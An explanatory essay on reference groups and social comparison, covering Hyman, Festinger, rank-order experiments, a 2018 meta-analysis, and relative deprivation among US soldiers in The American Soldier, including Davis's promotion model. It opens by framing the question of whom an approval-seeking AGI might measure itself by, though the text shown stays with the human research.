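# Reference groups: how people choose whose judgment to measure themselves by, and whether an AGI driven by approval would choose the same way

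## What a reference group is

A reference group is a set of people whose standards a person adopts, or whose position they compare with their own, whether or not they belong to the group. The social psychologist Herbert Hyman coined the term in 1942, and researchers have since used it to explain votes, opinions, purchases and satisfaction with pay. Much of their work concerns whether people choose the groups they measure themselves by or have those groups imposed on them by their situation. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has described a possible artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the general abilities of a human mind) that would have something like the human drive for approval. The same question applies to such a machine, because it too would need someone to seek approval from.

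The idea of a reference group began as a revision of two assumptions social scientists had made, that the group a person belongs to shapes that person's attitudes and that people judge how well they are doing by their place in the social hierarchy. Hyman, in the encyclopedia article *Reference Groups*, calls the evidence for both abundant but lists people who fit neither: the upper-class radical, the well-off person who feels deprived, and the nonconformist from an orthodox home. Ordinary English already had names for some of them, such as "the genteel poor" and "the Tory worker".

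Hyman distinguished two kinds of group that older assumptions had treated as one. A membership group is one a person belongs to, while a reference group is one the person refers to when forming a view or judging their own position, and it may be a different group. In *Reference Groups and Social Control* (1962), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani cites a study of a labor union in which most of the engineers opposed strikes and grievance procedures. They belonged to the union but saw its activities from the standpoint of the middle class. Shibutani also cites a study of the 1952 US presidential election, which found that the class people identified with was a better guide to their vote than the class an observer would have put them in.

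Not every odd case needs this explanation, since a person may depart from one group's views simply because they also belong to another. Hyman conceded this, but added that one would still want to know which membership weighs more. A worse problem is that a researcher who can name a hidden reference group after the fact can explain anyone's views. Hyman admitted he hoped the concept would protect the "cherished principles" about group influence, which is a slightly worrying aim for a scientific concept, but he also repeated the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's warning that it was becoming "a magic term".

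Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the group separately from the attitude it is supposed to explain. Hyman (1960), in *Reflections on Reference Groups*, divided the measurement into survey questions about whether a person feels close to the group, whether they know it has a norm on the matter, what they think that norm is, and whether they think the group has any business pronouncing on it. Voting researchers at the University of Michigan had already put versions of these questions to national samples, and the answers predicted votes better than membership alone did. The question about what the norm is matters because a person who conforms to a norm the group does not actually hold will seem to an observer to be defying the group.

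### Rules and yardsticks

In 1952 the psychologist Harold Kelley distinguished normative from comparative reference groups, a distinction Hyman considered basic to the whole subject. A person takes values, attitudes and rules of conduct from a normative reference group, and judges their own standing or fortune against a comparative one.

The same group can both shape a person's standards and give her people to compare herself with. A newly qualified teacher, for example, learns from the other teachers at her school how strict to be, how much marking to take home, and what to think of parents who complain. She also compares herself with them to judge whether she is coping and whether her pay is fair. If she then finds out at a reunion what her university friends earn as lawyers, she may start to measure her salary against theirs without adopting any of their opinions about work. She may still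 take her idea of good teaching from her colleagues, or from a retired head teacher whose career she has never thought of comparing with her own.

The two functions can also interfere with each other. A group's norms may include rules about comparison, such as not measuring yourself against your betters or not looking down on people below you. Some of the people Hyman interviewed for the 1942 study claimed to compare themselves with nobody, because they disliked the idea on political grounds.

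Shibutani thought it a mistake to speak of two "functions", since the word implies one kind of thing with two uses. People can compare themselves with almost anything, including a single acquaintance or an impersonal standard of measurement. They can even compare themselves with a group they know almost nothing about, because a stereotype is enough. Taking over a group's outlook requires much more, and knowing that other people are better off doesn't lead anyone to see the world as those people do. Shibutani asked whether the two sorts of group form and change under the same conditions, and clearly expected the answer to be no. The labels remain in use, but the objection is a good one. We may learn very little about whose values people absorb from evidence about whose salary they look at.

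### Groups against, single people, and several at once

People also form their views in opposition to a group's norms. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb called such groups negative reference groups, to distinguish them from positive ones. A negative group gives more guidance when there are fewer alternatives to it. An American who reacts against the Republican Party more or less automatically sides with the Democrats, but a teenager who reacts against their parents still has many other groups to choose from. Hyman suspected that people in the teenager's position would have vaguer and less consistent attitudes, but knew of no test of the idea.

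The standard can also be a single person. Over half of Hyman's original subjects judged their status against particular people, or reference individuals, and Hyman complained in 1960 that researchers had almost forgotten this. A reference individual may be a neighbor or someone the admirer will never meet. Sometimes the individual represents a group, as a union leader may represent the union, and then it is hard to tell whether the influence comes from the person or the group.

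Most people also have several reference groups and rely on each only for certain matters. Someone may look to colleagues on professional conduct, to a church on marriage and to old school friends on who has succeeded in life. Shibutani points out that the groups mostly agree, or that people meet them in separate settings and never notice a conflict. For example, the family of a soldier who volunteers for dangerous duty may be frightened, but they admire courage as much as the soldier's comrades do.

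Sometimes the clash is unavoidable. Shibutani describes the Protestant ministers of Little Rock, Arkansas, during the conflict over school integration in 1957. Most of them favored integration but could not say so openly without losing part of their congregations, and a minister whose congregation shrank had failed by the standards of the profession.

### Three meanings of "whose judgment"

The ministers' trouble shows why the question "whose judgment matters to you?" is ambiguous. It can mean whose rules you accept, whose position you compare with your own, or whose approval you want. The ministers did not accept their congregations' rules on integration, and comparison mattered little, but they badly needed the congregations' approval.

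People do not always want approval for calculated reasons. A woman who left her parents' church twenty years ago may reject everything it teaches and still be miserable when her mother disapproves of her. The reverse also happens when people live by the rules of long-dead authors, who cannot approve of them.

The classic theory covers rules and comparison. Kelley's split, as Hyman reports it, has no separate category for approval, which tends to be included under the normative heading. Hyman comes close to discussing approval when he writes about power. Membership groups can reward and punish, so they can make people conform even without identifying with the group, whereas a group that a person merely looks up to can influence them only through identification. Hyman therefore hypothesized that the attitude a person holds reflects the reference group, while the attitude they express reflects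 the membership group. Little Rock fits this hypothesis rather well. Other writers give approval more attention. Shibutani's definition of a reference group includes an audience before whom a person tries "to maintain or enhance his standing", and EBSCO's reference article *Reference Groups and Role Models* lists audience groups as a separate type alongside normative and comparison groups.

### Where the idea came from

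The subject started with approval. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the philosopher and psychologist William James held that people have an innate wish for others to notice them, and notice them favorably. He thought a man has, in practice, a different social self for each group whose opinion he cares about, so a boy who is demure with his parents may swear like a pirate among his friends.

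James then asked how anyone manages to defy their own circle. A Protestant who turns Catholic loses the good opinion of family, club and "set". James thought such a person draws strength from imagining better judges elsewhere, who would approve if they knew. These judges may be future generations who will never hear of the convert, and the ultimate judge is God. James called this substituting "higher tribunals for lower" and regarded it as the only way the social self makes progress. He allowed that some people feel the presence of an ideal spectator more strongly than others, but thought that those who claim to have none deceive themselves.

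The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley based his idea of an imagined judge, in *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902), on observations of small children. From about the age of three, his son talked aloud when playing alone, usually to an unnamed "you". Cooley argued that adults do the same silently, and that all higher thought is a kind of conversation with an imagined partner. This partner changes easily and tends to resemble the last person of strong character one has met. After talking with someone with a strong personality, Cooley would pick up a book and hear it in that person's voice. He believed that people absorb opinions and moral standards from others in the same way.

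James and Cooley differ on whether people choose whose judgment matters to them. James's convert disregards the verdict of the people nearby and appeals to judges the convert has chosen. In Cooley's account, a person thinking gets an interlocutor "from the accessible environment", perhaps without noticing.

Hyman named the idea in *The Psychology of Status*, a 1942 monograph that soon went out of print. The concept became fashionable only after 1950, when the sociologists Robert Merton and Alice Kitt published a long essay on *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War. The study had explained some puzzling complaints by relative deprivation, the sense of being worse off than one should be compared with somebody else. Merton and Kitt treated this as one case of a general theory of reference groups, which would cover both where people get their standards and the consequences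 of getting them there.

In *The Reference Group Reconsidered*, Manford Kuhn (1964), also a sociologist, gave a less flattering reason for the concept's popularity. It suited large surveys, which were then spreading, because researchers could turn it into a few simple questions. Kuhn objected that the "groups" in those questions were often mere categories, such as new recruits or men with a certain length of overseas service. People don't talk to a category or learn a language from one. He wanted to study instead the people to whom a person is most deeply committed and whose conversation maintains or changes that person's self-image. This seems a fair criticism of the normative research, but it applies less to the comparative research, since people can compare themselves with a category.

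### A group as a way of seeing

Shibutani's own view departs further from Hyman's, since he sees a reference group as above all the group whose supposed perspective a person uses to organize what they see. A prostitute and a social worker who walk through the same slum notice different things, and each has learned from other people what to notice.

Shibutani's most striking evidence is an experiment by James Bagby. Mexican and American subjects looked through a stereoscope at ten pairs of slides. Each pair had an image familiar to Mexicans, such as a matador, on one side and a similar image familiar to Americans, such as a baseball player, on the other. With a few exceptions, the subjects saw only the picture from their own culture. The result supports the claim that groups shape perception, but it doesn't show anyone choosing a group, since the subjects hadn't chosen the country they grew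 up in.

On this account, people acquire perspectives through communication, and they gain a new one each time they join a circle of friends or start reading a periodical. The group whose perspective they take need not be present, or even exist. Shibutani mentions artists who work for a more sensible future audience, and Southerners who judge current events from the standpoint of a Confederacy they know only from books.

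### What might decide the choice

Kuhn complained that the successors of James and Cooley had left a basic question open: "By what process do one's others get selected?" The literature contains at least six answers, and several of them could be true at once.

- People turn to others whom they see as similar to themselves in the respects that matter, a hypothesis known as the similarity principle.
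- People use the groups to which they have most exposure, because their institutions, acquaintances and reading keep those groups in front of them.
- People pick groups that protect their self-regard or help them to improve themselves.
- People look to groups they aspire to join, and may take on the values of such a group before it admits them, which Merton called anticipatory socialization.
- People adopt groups whose norms fit the values they already hold.
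- People take their standards from those they like or admire, and from the groups that those people represent.

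## Hyman's interviews and later experiments on whom people compare themselves with

For his 1942 monograph *The Psychology of Status*, Hyman interviewed people about their own standing and asked whom they had in mind when they judged it. He covered several kinds of status, including economic, social, intellectual and cultural standing and physical attractiveness, because a person can rank differently on each. According to his later article *Reference Groups*, some people compared themselves with a different group for each kind.

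Politics led some people to refuse comparison altogether, and those who did compare used groups that clearly reflected their political attitudes. Someone who is already a radical may be more inclined to notice the rich, which complicates the idea that people become radicals because they notice that others are richer.

Hyman also found that likeness, which he called affinity, often drew people's attention to a group, but sometimes a group stood out because its status was so different from their own. A live-in servant, for example, may think about her employers' position every day because the gap is so wide. If both likeness and contrast can draw attention to a group, similarity alone won't tell us whether one person compares themselves with another. We would also need to know when likeness matters and when contrast does, which the interviews did not show.

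Over half of the subjects named particular people, who are harder to study than groups because some of them may live far away. Hyman complained in 1960 that research on personal influence had concentrated on people who meet face to face. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld had gone a little further in their book *Personal Influence*. They asked people to name the experts they trusted on public affairs, asked those experts to name their own, and then repeated the step once more. The experts were quite different from the acquaintances who gave people everyday advice. But Katz and Lazarsfeld stayed within one community, and Hyman expected more surprises from a study that followed the chain beyond it.

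### Setting the group by experiment

The interviews could show which groups people compared themselves with, but not whether the group affected how they rated themselves. To test that, Hyman then ran an experiment in which he assigned each person's reference group and changed only the group. Neither the encyclopedia article nor the 1960 address reports how much the ratings changed.

A change in the ratings would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of it is arithmetic. Suppose a lawyer earns more than nine in ten adults, but half of the lawyers in her city earn more than she does. If an interviewer asks her to rate her income among all adults and then among lawyers, she should give a lower answer the second time, even if she has no feelings about money. To show that the reference group matters psychologically, a researcher has to find a change in something that her rank doesn't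 determine by arithmetic, such as how satisfied she is.

Hyman chose the groups himself, so the experiment also can't show how people choose them. It does show why the choice is worth studying. If the same person can rank high or low depending on the group, then whatever determines the group affects a good deal of how that person sees their own life.

### Festinger's theory of social comparison

The social psychologist Leon Festinger set out a general theory of why people compare themselves with others. *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) opens with the hypothesis that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They want to know whether their opinions are right and what they can do, because mistakes about either will get them into trouble.

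People can sometimes test their abilities without anyone else's help. A person who wonders whether they can lift a suitcase onto a rack can try it. Festinger thought that people turn to others when no such test is available. A runner can time herself with a stopwatch, but she needs other runners' times to know whether she is fast. If she thinks a politician is dishonest, she has no similar way to measure whether she is right.

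Festinger's similarity hypothesis proposed that people are less likely to compare themselves with someone the more that person differs from them in ability or opinion. Someone who has just learned chess doesn't measure their play against the masters, partly because the comparison would be imprecise. A beginner who loses to a grandmaster in twelve moves learns almost nothing about how good they are for a beginner, whereas a narrow loss to another beginner is informative.

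Festinger thought people feel a constant pressure to improve their abilities, at least in Western culture, and he called this a unidirectional drive upward. Opinions have no equivalent, because no opinion on the politician is "higher" than the others in the way that a faster time is better than a slower one. For abilities, the theory combines a preference for people close to one's own level with a wish to improve, so the natural person to compare oneself with is somebody slightly better.

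The theory was also about groups, which later researchers tended to forget. When members of a group disagree, they can argue until their opinions converge, and they may reject anyone who refuses to change their mind. Persuasion can't make someone a better runner, so people deal with large differences in ability by no longer comparing themselves with those far above or below them. Festinger recognized that they can't always do this. A weak pupil who can't leave a strong class has to keep comparing, and is likely to feel like a failure. In the theory, then, circumstances can force people into a comparison, although its best-known hypothesis is about comparisons they choose freely.

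If "similar" means similar in the ability itself, a person must already know roughly how good someone else is before deciding whether to compare, and it isn't obvious what is left to find out. In 1977 the psychologists George Goethals and John Darley suggested that people look for similarity in related attributes, meaning characteristics that help to predict performance. A swimmer who wants to know whether she is any good compares herself with others of her own age and sex who train about as much as she does, and she can choose them without knowing their times. Merton and Kitt had already proposed that soldiers compare themselves only with people who are somewhat like them in status.

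The sociologist Ralph Turner argued that people ignore groups whose standing is too high or too low to be relevant to them. Hyman's article gives the example of the Amba of East Africa, who accepted lower wages from Europeans than from African employers of another tribe and explained that Europeans were too rich to compare themselves with. Turner's college students mostly compared themselves with higher-standing groups that they expected to overtake later in life. A student who plans to be a surgeon, for example, has some reason to treat surgeons as relevant already.

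Later psychologists extended Festinger's theory beyond opinions and abilities. The encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes* mentions emotions, health, relationships and personality traits, as well as comparisons with oneself at another time. A runner, for example, may care mostly about whether she is faster than she was last year, so she hardly needs to choose other people to compare herself with.

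### Choosing whose score to see

In the 1960s the psychologist Ladd Wheeler devised the rank-order method, a simple way to test whom people compare themselves with. A small group takes a test, and the experimenter tells each participant their own score and rank. The participant then names the rank of the person whose score they would like to see. Because the participant knows only the others' ranks, the choice should show what they want from the comparison.

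Suppose nine people take a test of some desirable ability. One of them, Anna, learns that she scored 64 and came fifth. The other eight scores are hidden, but she may ask to see one. Here is what she would learn from four of her options.

| Rank Anna asks for | Score she would see | What she would learn |
|---|---:|---|
| First | 88 | How high the scores go |
| Fourth | 67 | How far behind the next person she is |
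| Sixth | 55 | How far ahead she is of the person below |
| Ninth | 41 | How low the scores go |

If Anna wants to feel good, she should ask for the ninth score, or perhaps the sixth. If Festinger is right, she should ask for the fourth, which belongs to someone similar to her and a little better. She may also ask for the top score, either to learn from the best or because she has no idea whether 64 is respectable. An experimenter who saw only her choice couldn't tell which reason she had.

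In *Factors determining choice of a comparison other*, Wheeler, Shaver and colleagues (1969) separated some of these motives. They tested people in groups of nine and told every participant that they had come fifth. Some groups believed the test measured intellectual flexibility, a desirable trait, and others believed it measured intellectual rigidity. The experimenters also told some participants, but not others, the approximate range of scores.

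Participants who didn't know the range tended to ask first for the highest number. They seem to have wanted to learn the range. Ambition is a hard explanation to support, because in the rigidity groups the highest number would belong to the most rigid person. Participants who already knew the range behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. They looked toward more flexible or less rigid people, the desirable direction, and most often chose the person there who was nearest to themselves.

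Wheeler and colleagues also asked for a second choice. They concluded that people first find the ends of the scale, then try to confirm that they resemble those who are doing better, and then that they differ from those who are doing worse. If so, a person who compares themselves with someone better isn't necessarily being hard on themselves. Anna, who is three points behind the person in fourth place, may conclude that she is practically as good.

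In another version of the experiment, the experimenters asked participants which member of the group they would like to interact with later in the hour, rather than whose score they wanted to see. The strongest tendency was now to choose the two people at the desirable extreme, although participants also chose the most similar people, and the very best and worst, more often than chance would predict. When they expected to meet the person, they cared more about how attractive that person was. One rule may not describe both choices, because people seem to weigh things differently when deciding whose score to look at than when deciding whom to spend time with.

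### What sixty years of experiments add up to

Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on*, pooled research from 145 publications. They separated studies of whom people choose to compare themselves with (selection) from studies of how people feel and rate themselves afterwards (reaction).

When studies let participants compare themselves with someone better or someone worse, those who had not been threatened strongly preferred the better person. Gerber and colleagues found no sign that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, had produced this preference. Even when experimenters had threatened participants' self-regard, for example with a bad result, most did not choose to compare themselves with someone worse, though doing so might have comforted them.

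The preference for looking upward was harder to see when participants could also choose someone at their own level. This seems important because a person who has to choose between someone above and someone below may choose the one above only for lack of a better option, and most people outside a laboratory have plenty of equals to compare themselves with. This result also fits Festinger's original hypothesis rather better than the finding that people look upward.

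In the reaction studies, the most common effect by far was contrast, in which people rate themselves lower after comparing themselves with someone better and higher after comparing themselves with someone worse. In the opposite effect, assimilation, people rate themselves closer to the person they compared themselves with, as Anna might after seeing the 67. Assimilation was rare, and Gerber and colleagues found at most a very weak version of it even when experimenters had first primed participants to notice similarities.

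Contrast was strongest when researchers told some participants that they had done better than another person and others that they had done worse. The estimated effect was then between −0.65 and −0.75 standard deviations for ratings of ability and between −0.65 and −0.83 for mood, which is large by the norms of social psychology. Effects were also strong for traits that were new to the participants, about which they presumably had no settled view of themselves to defend. When experimenters had primed people to look for differences, the effect was between −0.27 and −0.44.

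Most of the experiments lacked a control group that made no comparison, so it is often unclear whether people felt worse after comparing themselves with someone doing better, felt better after comparing themselves with someone doing worse, or both. The few studies with such a group found that the two effects were similar in size.

Gerber and colleagues point out a puzzle in their meta-analysis. People choose to compare themselves with those who are doing better, and they usually think less of themselves as a result. Perhaps they want the information and accept feeling worse, or perhaps they expect to find that they are nearly as good and are often wrong. Both explanations fit the results better than the idea that people choose comparisons to feel good about themselves, since anyone who wanted only that would learn fairly quickly to look at people doing worse.

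### Comparing with people who are worse off

The evidence for self-protection comes mostly from outside the rank-order experiments. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Wills argued that people in distress compare themselves with someone less fortunate because it makes them feel better. He drew on research into subjects as varied as scapegoating, hostile humor and the way frightened people seek each other's company. He expected this downward comparison especially from people with low self-esteem. He also thought most people have mixed feelings about it, since taking comfort in someone else's bad luck is not very admirable.

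The best-known support came from Joanne Wood, Shelley Taylor and Rosemary Lichtman's interviews with 78 women with breast cancer. They recorded the comparisons the women made unprompted, along with their answers to direct questions. Most of the unprompted comparisons were with someone worse off. Women who had only a lump removed felt sorry for women who had lost a breast, and older women who had lost a breast felt sorry for younger ones, who they thought must find it much harder. Some women seemed to compare themselves with an imagined patient who was coping badly rather than anyone they had met.

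These interviews, which the three published in 1985, show a freedom that the rank-order method removes. The women could choose whom they compared themselves with and in what respect, and they could make someone up if no real person was suitable. Having that much control makes it easier to protect yourself. Under the rank-order method, Anna can't decide that the test doesn't matter or that she did well for someone with a headache.

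On the other hand, a woman who tells an interviewer that others have it worse may be showing that she is brave, or just being polite. The interviews also recorded what the women said about themselves, while a rank-order experiment records what information a person asks for. In 1989 Taylor and Marci Lobel proposed that people under threat evaluate themselves against those who are worse off but seek contact with those who are doing better, who can offer hope and useful advice. If that is right, the experiments and the interviews with cancer patients don't contradict each other much, because a patient can think she is luckier than most and still want to meet someone who has recovered.

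Also in 1989, Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major tried to explain why studies often didn't find the low self-esteem that many psychologists had assumed members of groups that others look down on must have. They suggested that belonging to such a group might protect a person's self-esteem in several ways. Members can put a rejection down to prejudice, decide that the things their group does badly at don't matter, or compare themselves mainly with each other and so avoid the painful comparison with people who have more.

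Crocker and Major gave three possible reasons why people compare themselves with members of their own group. They may mostly meet members of that group, particularly where neighborhoods, schools and jobs are segregated. They may find those comparisons the most informative, because members of the group face the same obstacles. Or they may prefer them because comparing themselves with people outside the group is painful. All three reasons predict the same behavior, so observing that disabled workers compare their careers with those of other disabled workers reveals very little about why they do it. The comparison may protect self-esteem even if nobody chose it for that purpose. That protection may also do harm, since people who never compare themselves with a better-treated group may not notice that they have a grievance.

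The evidence on self-protection seems weakest here. It shows that people often end up with comparisons that comfort them, but usually not that they sought them out for comfort. To show that, a researcher would have to hold constant who is available and who is similar. The rank-order method does this, and in rank-order studies the preference for comparing oneself with people ranked lower mostly does not appear.

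### How far a score in a laboratory resembles a group in life

Participants in a rank-order experiment receive a list of people and choose one to compare themselves with. In ordinary life, Anna must first come to think of herself as a runner, a mother or an employee of a certain firm before particular people become candidates for comparison. Hyman's interviews were largely about that earlier step. The experiments start after it, so they are good evidence about whether people compare themselves with those ranked above or below them, but rather poor evidence about how they come to use that scale and that group of people.

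The choice in these experiments also has unusually few consequences, since the participant sees one stranger's score and then goes home. In life, a reference group usually consists of people one has to keep meeting, and Wheeler and colleagues already found a different pattern when participants expected to meet the person they chose. People may also compare themselves with someone, such as a sister, for decades without ever having decided to.

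In 1992 Wheeler and Kunitate Miyake published a study in which students recorded their comparisons as they occurred in daily life. Much as in the laboratory, the students felt worse after comparing themselves with people who were doing better and better after comparing themselves with people who were doing worse. But they tended to make upward comparisons when they were already in a low mood, which is the opposite of what Wills's theory predicts. It looks as though unhappy people notice those who are doing better because unhappy thoughts are already on their minds. If so, the comparison results from the mood instead of relieving it, and hardly counts as a choice.

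On social media, people don't select their comparisons one by one. Users mostly post their successes and their better photographs, so a feed shows many people who seem to be doing well and few who seem to be doing badly. PsyPost's *Upward comparison on social media harms body image, self-esteem, and psychological well-being* describes a meta-analysis of 48 experiments with 7,679 participants, whose average age was 22 and who came mostly from the United States and Australia. Upward comparison made people feel worse more often than it inspired them. The experimenters assigned the images at random, so this is fairly good evidence about the effects of upward comparison, but the experiments don't show whom the participants would have looked at if they had been free to choose.

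No large replication of the rank-order experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Newer work has concentrated on how comparison affects health and mood. *Unraveling Social Comparison in Mental Health*, a review of 72 studies of people with mental disorders, found a strong correlation between social comparison and mental health. But it found too little research that follows people over time, so the correlation can't show whether comparison causes illness or results from it. The review's model starts with a person "seeking or encountering" information about others. These are very different situations, and nearly all of the rank-order research concerns seeking.

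Hyman suggested how the two principles might fit together. In *Reference Groups* he distinguished the pull of what people would like to believe from the pull of reality, meaning that institutions make some groups so prominent that people can hardly avoid them. He guessed that people have more freedom to please themselves when reality is "less highly structured". The women with breast cancer had a lot of this freedom, because probably few of them knew many other patients well. A worker whose employer posts everyone's sales figures on the wall has much less. Nobody appears to have tested the guess directly, but it explains the pattern of results better than either principle does alone.

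### Measuring a reference group

If people can measure themselves against an imagined patient or a distant surgeon, an outsider can't work out their reference groups from their address and occupation. Hyman drew this conclusion from his interviews, and in 1960 he insisted that reference groups must be "determined by empirical means, not imputed arbitrarily". Otherwise, the concept becomes the "magic term" that Sherif warned about.

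The most obvious way to study comparative reference groups is to ask people whom they compare themselves with, as researchers have done with workers and their wages. But a direct question can suggest an answer, so other researchers have looked for groups that people mention unprompted. Eric Stern and Suzanne Keller went through French surveys on personal satisfaction and noted which groups came up. Kuhn devised a test that asks people to answer "Who am I?" in their own words, and researchers look at the social categories in the answers. This avoids suggestion, but someone who writes "nurse" hasn't said that they compare themselves with nurses.

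Normative groups need the longer set of questions about closeness, norms and legitimacy that Hyman set out in 1960. In practice the questions took forms such as these:

- The respondent says which social class they belong to, and then whether they ever think of themselves in terms of class. The two answers together predict attitudes better than the first alone, since people can place themselves in a class without caring about it.
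- The respondent says which of several groups matters most to them, as voters in the town of Elmira, New York, did in a study of the 1948 election.
- The respondent guesses how the members of a group will vote, and may answer that they are split or that the respondent has no idea.
- The respondent guesses separately for the group as a whole, for its local members and for its leaders. The Michigan researchers did this in 1956, which helped to show whether a person was following a group or an individual who spoke for it.

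Hyman reanalyzed the Michigan data on how the public saw groups' voting habits. Members were more likely than outsiders to know that their group leaned a particular way, and members who felt closest to the group knew this best. Outsiders knew more if they lived near the group. Non-Catholics in the North were more aware of a Catholic vote than non-Catholics in the South, and non-farmers in farming areas were more aware of a farm vote than similar people in factory areas. People can't follow a norm they have never heard of, so their surroundings affect which groups they can choose from.

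Hyman realized that survey researchers would find his full set of questions too long to use, so he suggested simpler substitutes. An interviewer could ask how long a man had belonged to his union, or how often a family had moved. Researchers could also make better use of facts they already collected. They commonly added education and occupation together into one index of status, so a well-educated person in a lowly job got the same score as a poorly educated person in a good one. Hyman thought this discarded the most interesting information, because the two people very probably compare themselves with different groups, and the graduate in the lowly job is likely to feel much more deprived.

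He cited Robert Kleiner's research on Black residents of Philadelphia in support. Those who had not migrated to the city had more education than the migrants but lower incomes. They also had more schizophrenia, although a conventional analysis would have predicted less because they were better educated. Kleiner saw the gap between schooling and reward as a source of strain. He may be right, but his explanation assumes that these people compared their incomes with those of others with the same schooling, and survey data on education and income can't establish whom they had in mind. Hyman admitted that his own proposals for using such data depended on similar assumptions, and that it would be "far better" to find out whom people compared themselves with.

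## Promotion in the wartime US Army and the idea of relative deprivation

*The American Soldier* (1949) made reference groups famous, but it did not find out whom people compared themselves with either. Its puzzling findings prompted Merton and Kitt's essay. The book came from surveys that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed for the US Army during the Second World War, in which his staff questioned about half a million soldiers. According to Jackson Toby's profile of Stouffer (2019), some senior officers disliked the idea because they feared that soldiers who were asked about morale might think they could question orders.

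One survey asked enlisted men whether "a soldier with ability has a good chance for promotion" in the army. Military policemen gave more hopeful answers than men in the Air Corps, and poorly educated men gave more hopeful answers than well-educated ones. The more hopeful groups actually had worse chances. *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, a set of workshop slides by Berger and Diekmann (2011), reports that 24 percent of the military police had been promoted two years after joining, against 47 percent of the Air Corps. Among men who had at least finished high school, Stouffer's team put the shares at 34 and 56 percent.

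Corporals and sergeants were more optimistic about promotion than privates were. But the difference between the branches remained when the team compared men of the same rank and similar schooling. Sergeants in the military police tended to be more hopeful than sergeants in the Air Corps, and the same was true of privates.

The soldiers were asked for their opinion of the promotion system, but later writers often describe the military police as happier, or as more satisfied with their own promotions. A man can think poorly of the promotion system and still enjoy his work. The words "with ability" in the question also matter. An airman who had seen half his comrades promoted, including a few he thought incompetent, might answer that ability had little to do with it, while fully expecting to be promoted himself.

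Stouffer argued that soldiers judged the promotion system by what had happened to the men around them. A military policeman with a high-school education who was still a private was in the same position as about two thirds of his equally educated comrades. An Air Corps private with the same education had seen most of his comrades get ahead of him, so he had more reason to feel frustrated and blame the system. Promotion also meant less in the Air Corps, because a new sergeant there had achieved only what most of his friends had.

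Military policemen compared themselves with other military policemen and not with airmen, whom they rarely met. This explains why the Air Corps's better promotion record didn't bother them. But comparison within each branch doesn't by itself explain why airmen, who were promoted more often, were more critical of the promotion system.

### Married men and Black soldiers

Stouffer's team used the same idea to explain several other results. Married soldiers, for example, were more likely than single ones to think the army should have left them at home. The team suggested that a married man compared himself both with the single men in his unit, who had given up less than he had, and with his married friends in civilian life, who had not been made to give up the same things.

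Pettigrew (2015) describes another example in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*. Black soldiers in Southern camps were more satisfied than those in Northern camps, even though the South was rigidly segregated. Stouffer's explanation was that Black soldiers in the South compared themselves with Black civilians there, not with Black soldiers in the North, whom they never saw. A soldier's pay and standing looked good next to those of Black civilians in a Southern town, but less good in the North, where Black civilians could earn decent wages in war factories.

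Each of these explanations uses a different comparison group. The military policemen compared themselves with soldiers in their own branch, the married men partly with civilians hundreds of miles away, and the Black soldiers with civilians outside the camp gates. Each choice is plausible, but it is unclear why a Black private in Georgia compared himself with Black farmhands rather than with the white privates in the same army.

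### Merton and Kitt's condition

Merton and Kitt tried to find the rule behind such choices. They noticed that *The American Soldier* never formally defined relative deprivation, and they thought "relative" was the more important word, since deprivation just happened to be what these soldiers were talking about. They focused on how people judge their situation by comparison with someone else, whether a comrade they deal with every day or a stranger with whom they share only a status.

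They inferred from the army's results that a man must perceive or imagine some likeness in status between himself and other people before he compares himself with them. The remaining differences then affect how he feels about the comparison. The married soldier shared army service with his comrades and marriage with his friends at home, so the one respect in which each group was better off stood out to him.

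The condition resembles Festinger's later similarity hypothesis, but it concerns a person's status rather than how well they perform. It also seems too easy to satisfy. Any two soldiers share an army, and any two Americans share a country, so the condition allows a Black private to compare himself with a white one, and a military policeman with an airman. It may be necessary for comparison, but it isn't enough to predict which of the permitted comparisons a person will make.

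Similarity is more useful for explaining why some comparisons hurt. The encyclopedia article *Reference Groups* describes Martin Patchen's research on industrial workers, who could accept earning less than someone older or better educated. They felt more deprived when someone otherwise just like them earned more. If soldiers reasoned this way, a private who had left school at fourteen could attribute a sergeant's promotion to schooling, but a private who had been to college could not, which may be why the better-educated men were more critical.

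The army assigned each man to a branch and a camp, and he saw the people there. None of these soldiers chose a comparison group in the way that people in Wheeler's experiments chose a score to look at. Hyman suspected that the army also made its most successful men hard to ignore, which would explain why some advantaged soldiers felt deprived. Only the married soldiers' comparison with absent friends came from outside the army. They brought it with them and did not forget it among strangers in a barracks.

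### Davis's arithmetic

In 1959 the sociologist James Davis turned the idea into a formal model that shows how more promotions can lead to more discontent. He assumed that a share *p* of the men in a branch win promotion, and that each man compares himself with one other man in the branch, picked at random. An unpromoted man feels deprived if he compares himself with a promoted one, which has probability *p*. A promoted man feels favored if he compares himself with an unpromoted one, which has probability 1 − *p*. A man who compares himself with someone of his own rank feels neither.

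Here is what happens to 100 men when promotion is rare and when it is common.

| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unpromoted men | 80 | 50 |
| Unpromoted men who feel deprived | 16 (20%) | 25 (50%) |
| Promoted men | 20 | 50 |
| Promoted men who feel favored | 16 (80%) | 25 (50%) |

When the army raises the promotion rate from a fifth to a half, unpromoted men become more likely to feel deprived and promoted men less likely to feel favored. Both groups are less content, although thirty more men in every hundred have been promoted. At the actual promotion rates, we would expect 24 percent of unpromoted military policemen to feel deprived, compared with 47 percent of unpromoted airmen. Among promoted men, we would expect 76 percent of the military policemen and 53 percent of the airmen to feel favored. This fits the survey, in which the military police were more hopeful at each rank.

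However, the model explains a little less than it seems to. Suppose each favored man counts as +1, each deprived man as −1 and everyone else as 0. When *p* is 0.2, the promoted men average +0.8 and the unpromoted −0.2, so the average for the whole branch is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. When *p* is 0.5, the promoted men average +0.5 and the unpromoted −0.5. Each group's average has fallen by 0.3, but the branch average is still zero because thirty men have moved from the less contented group to the more contented one.

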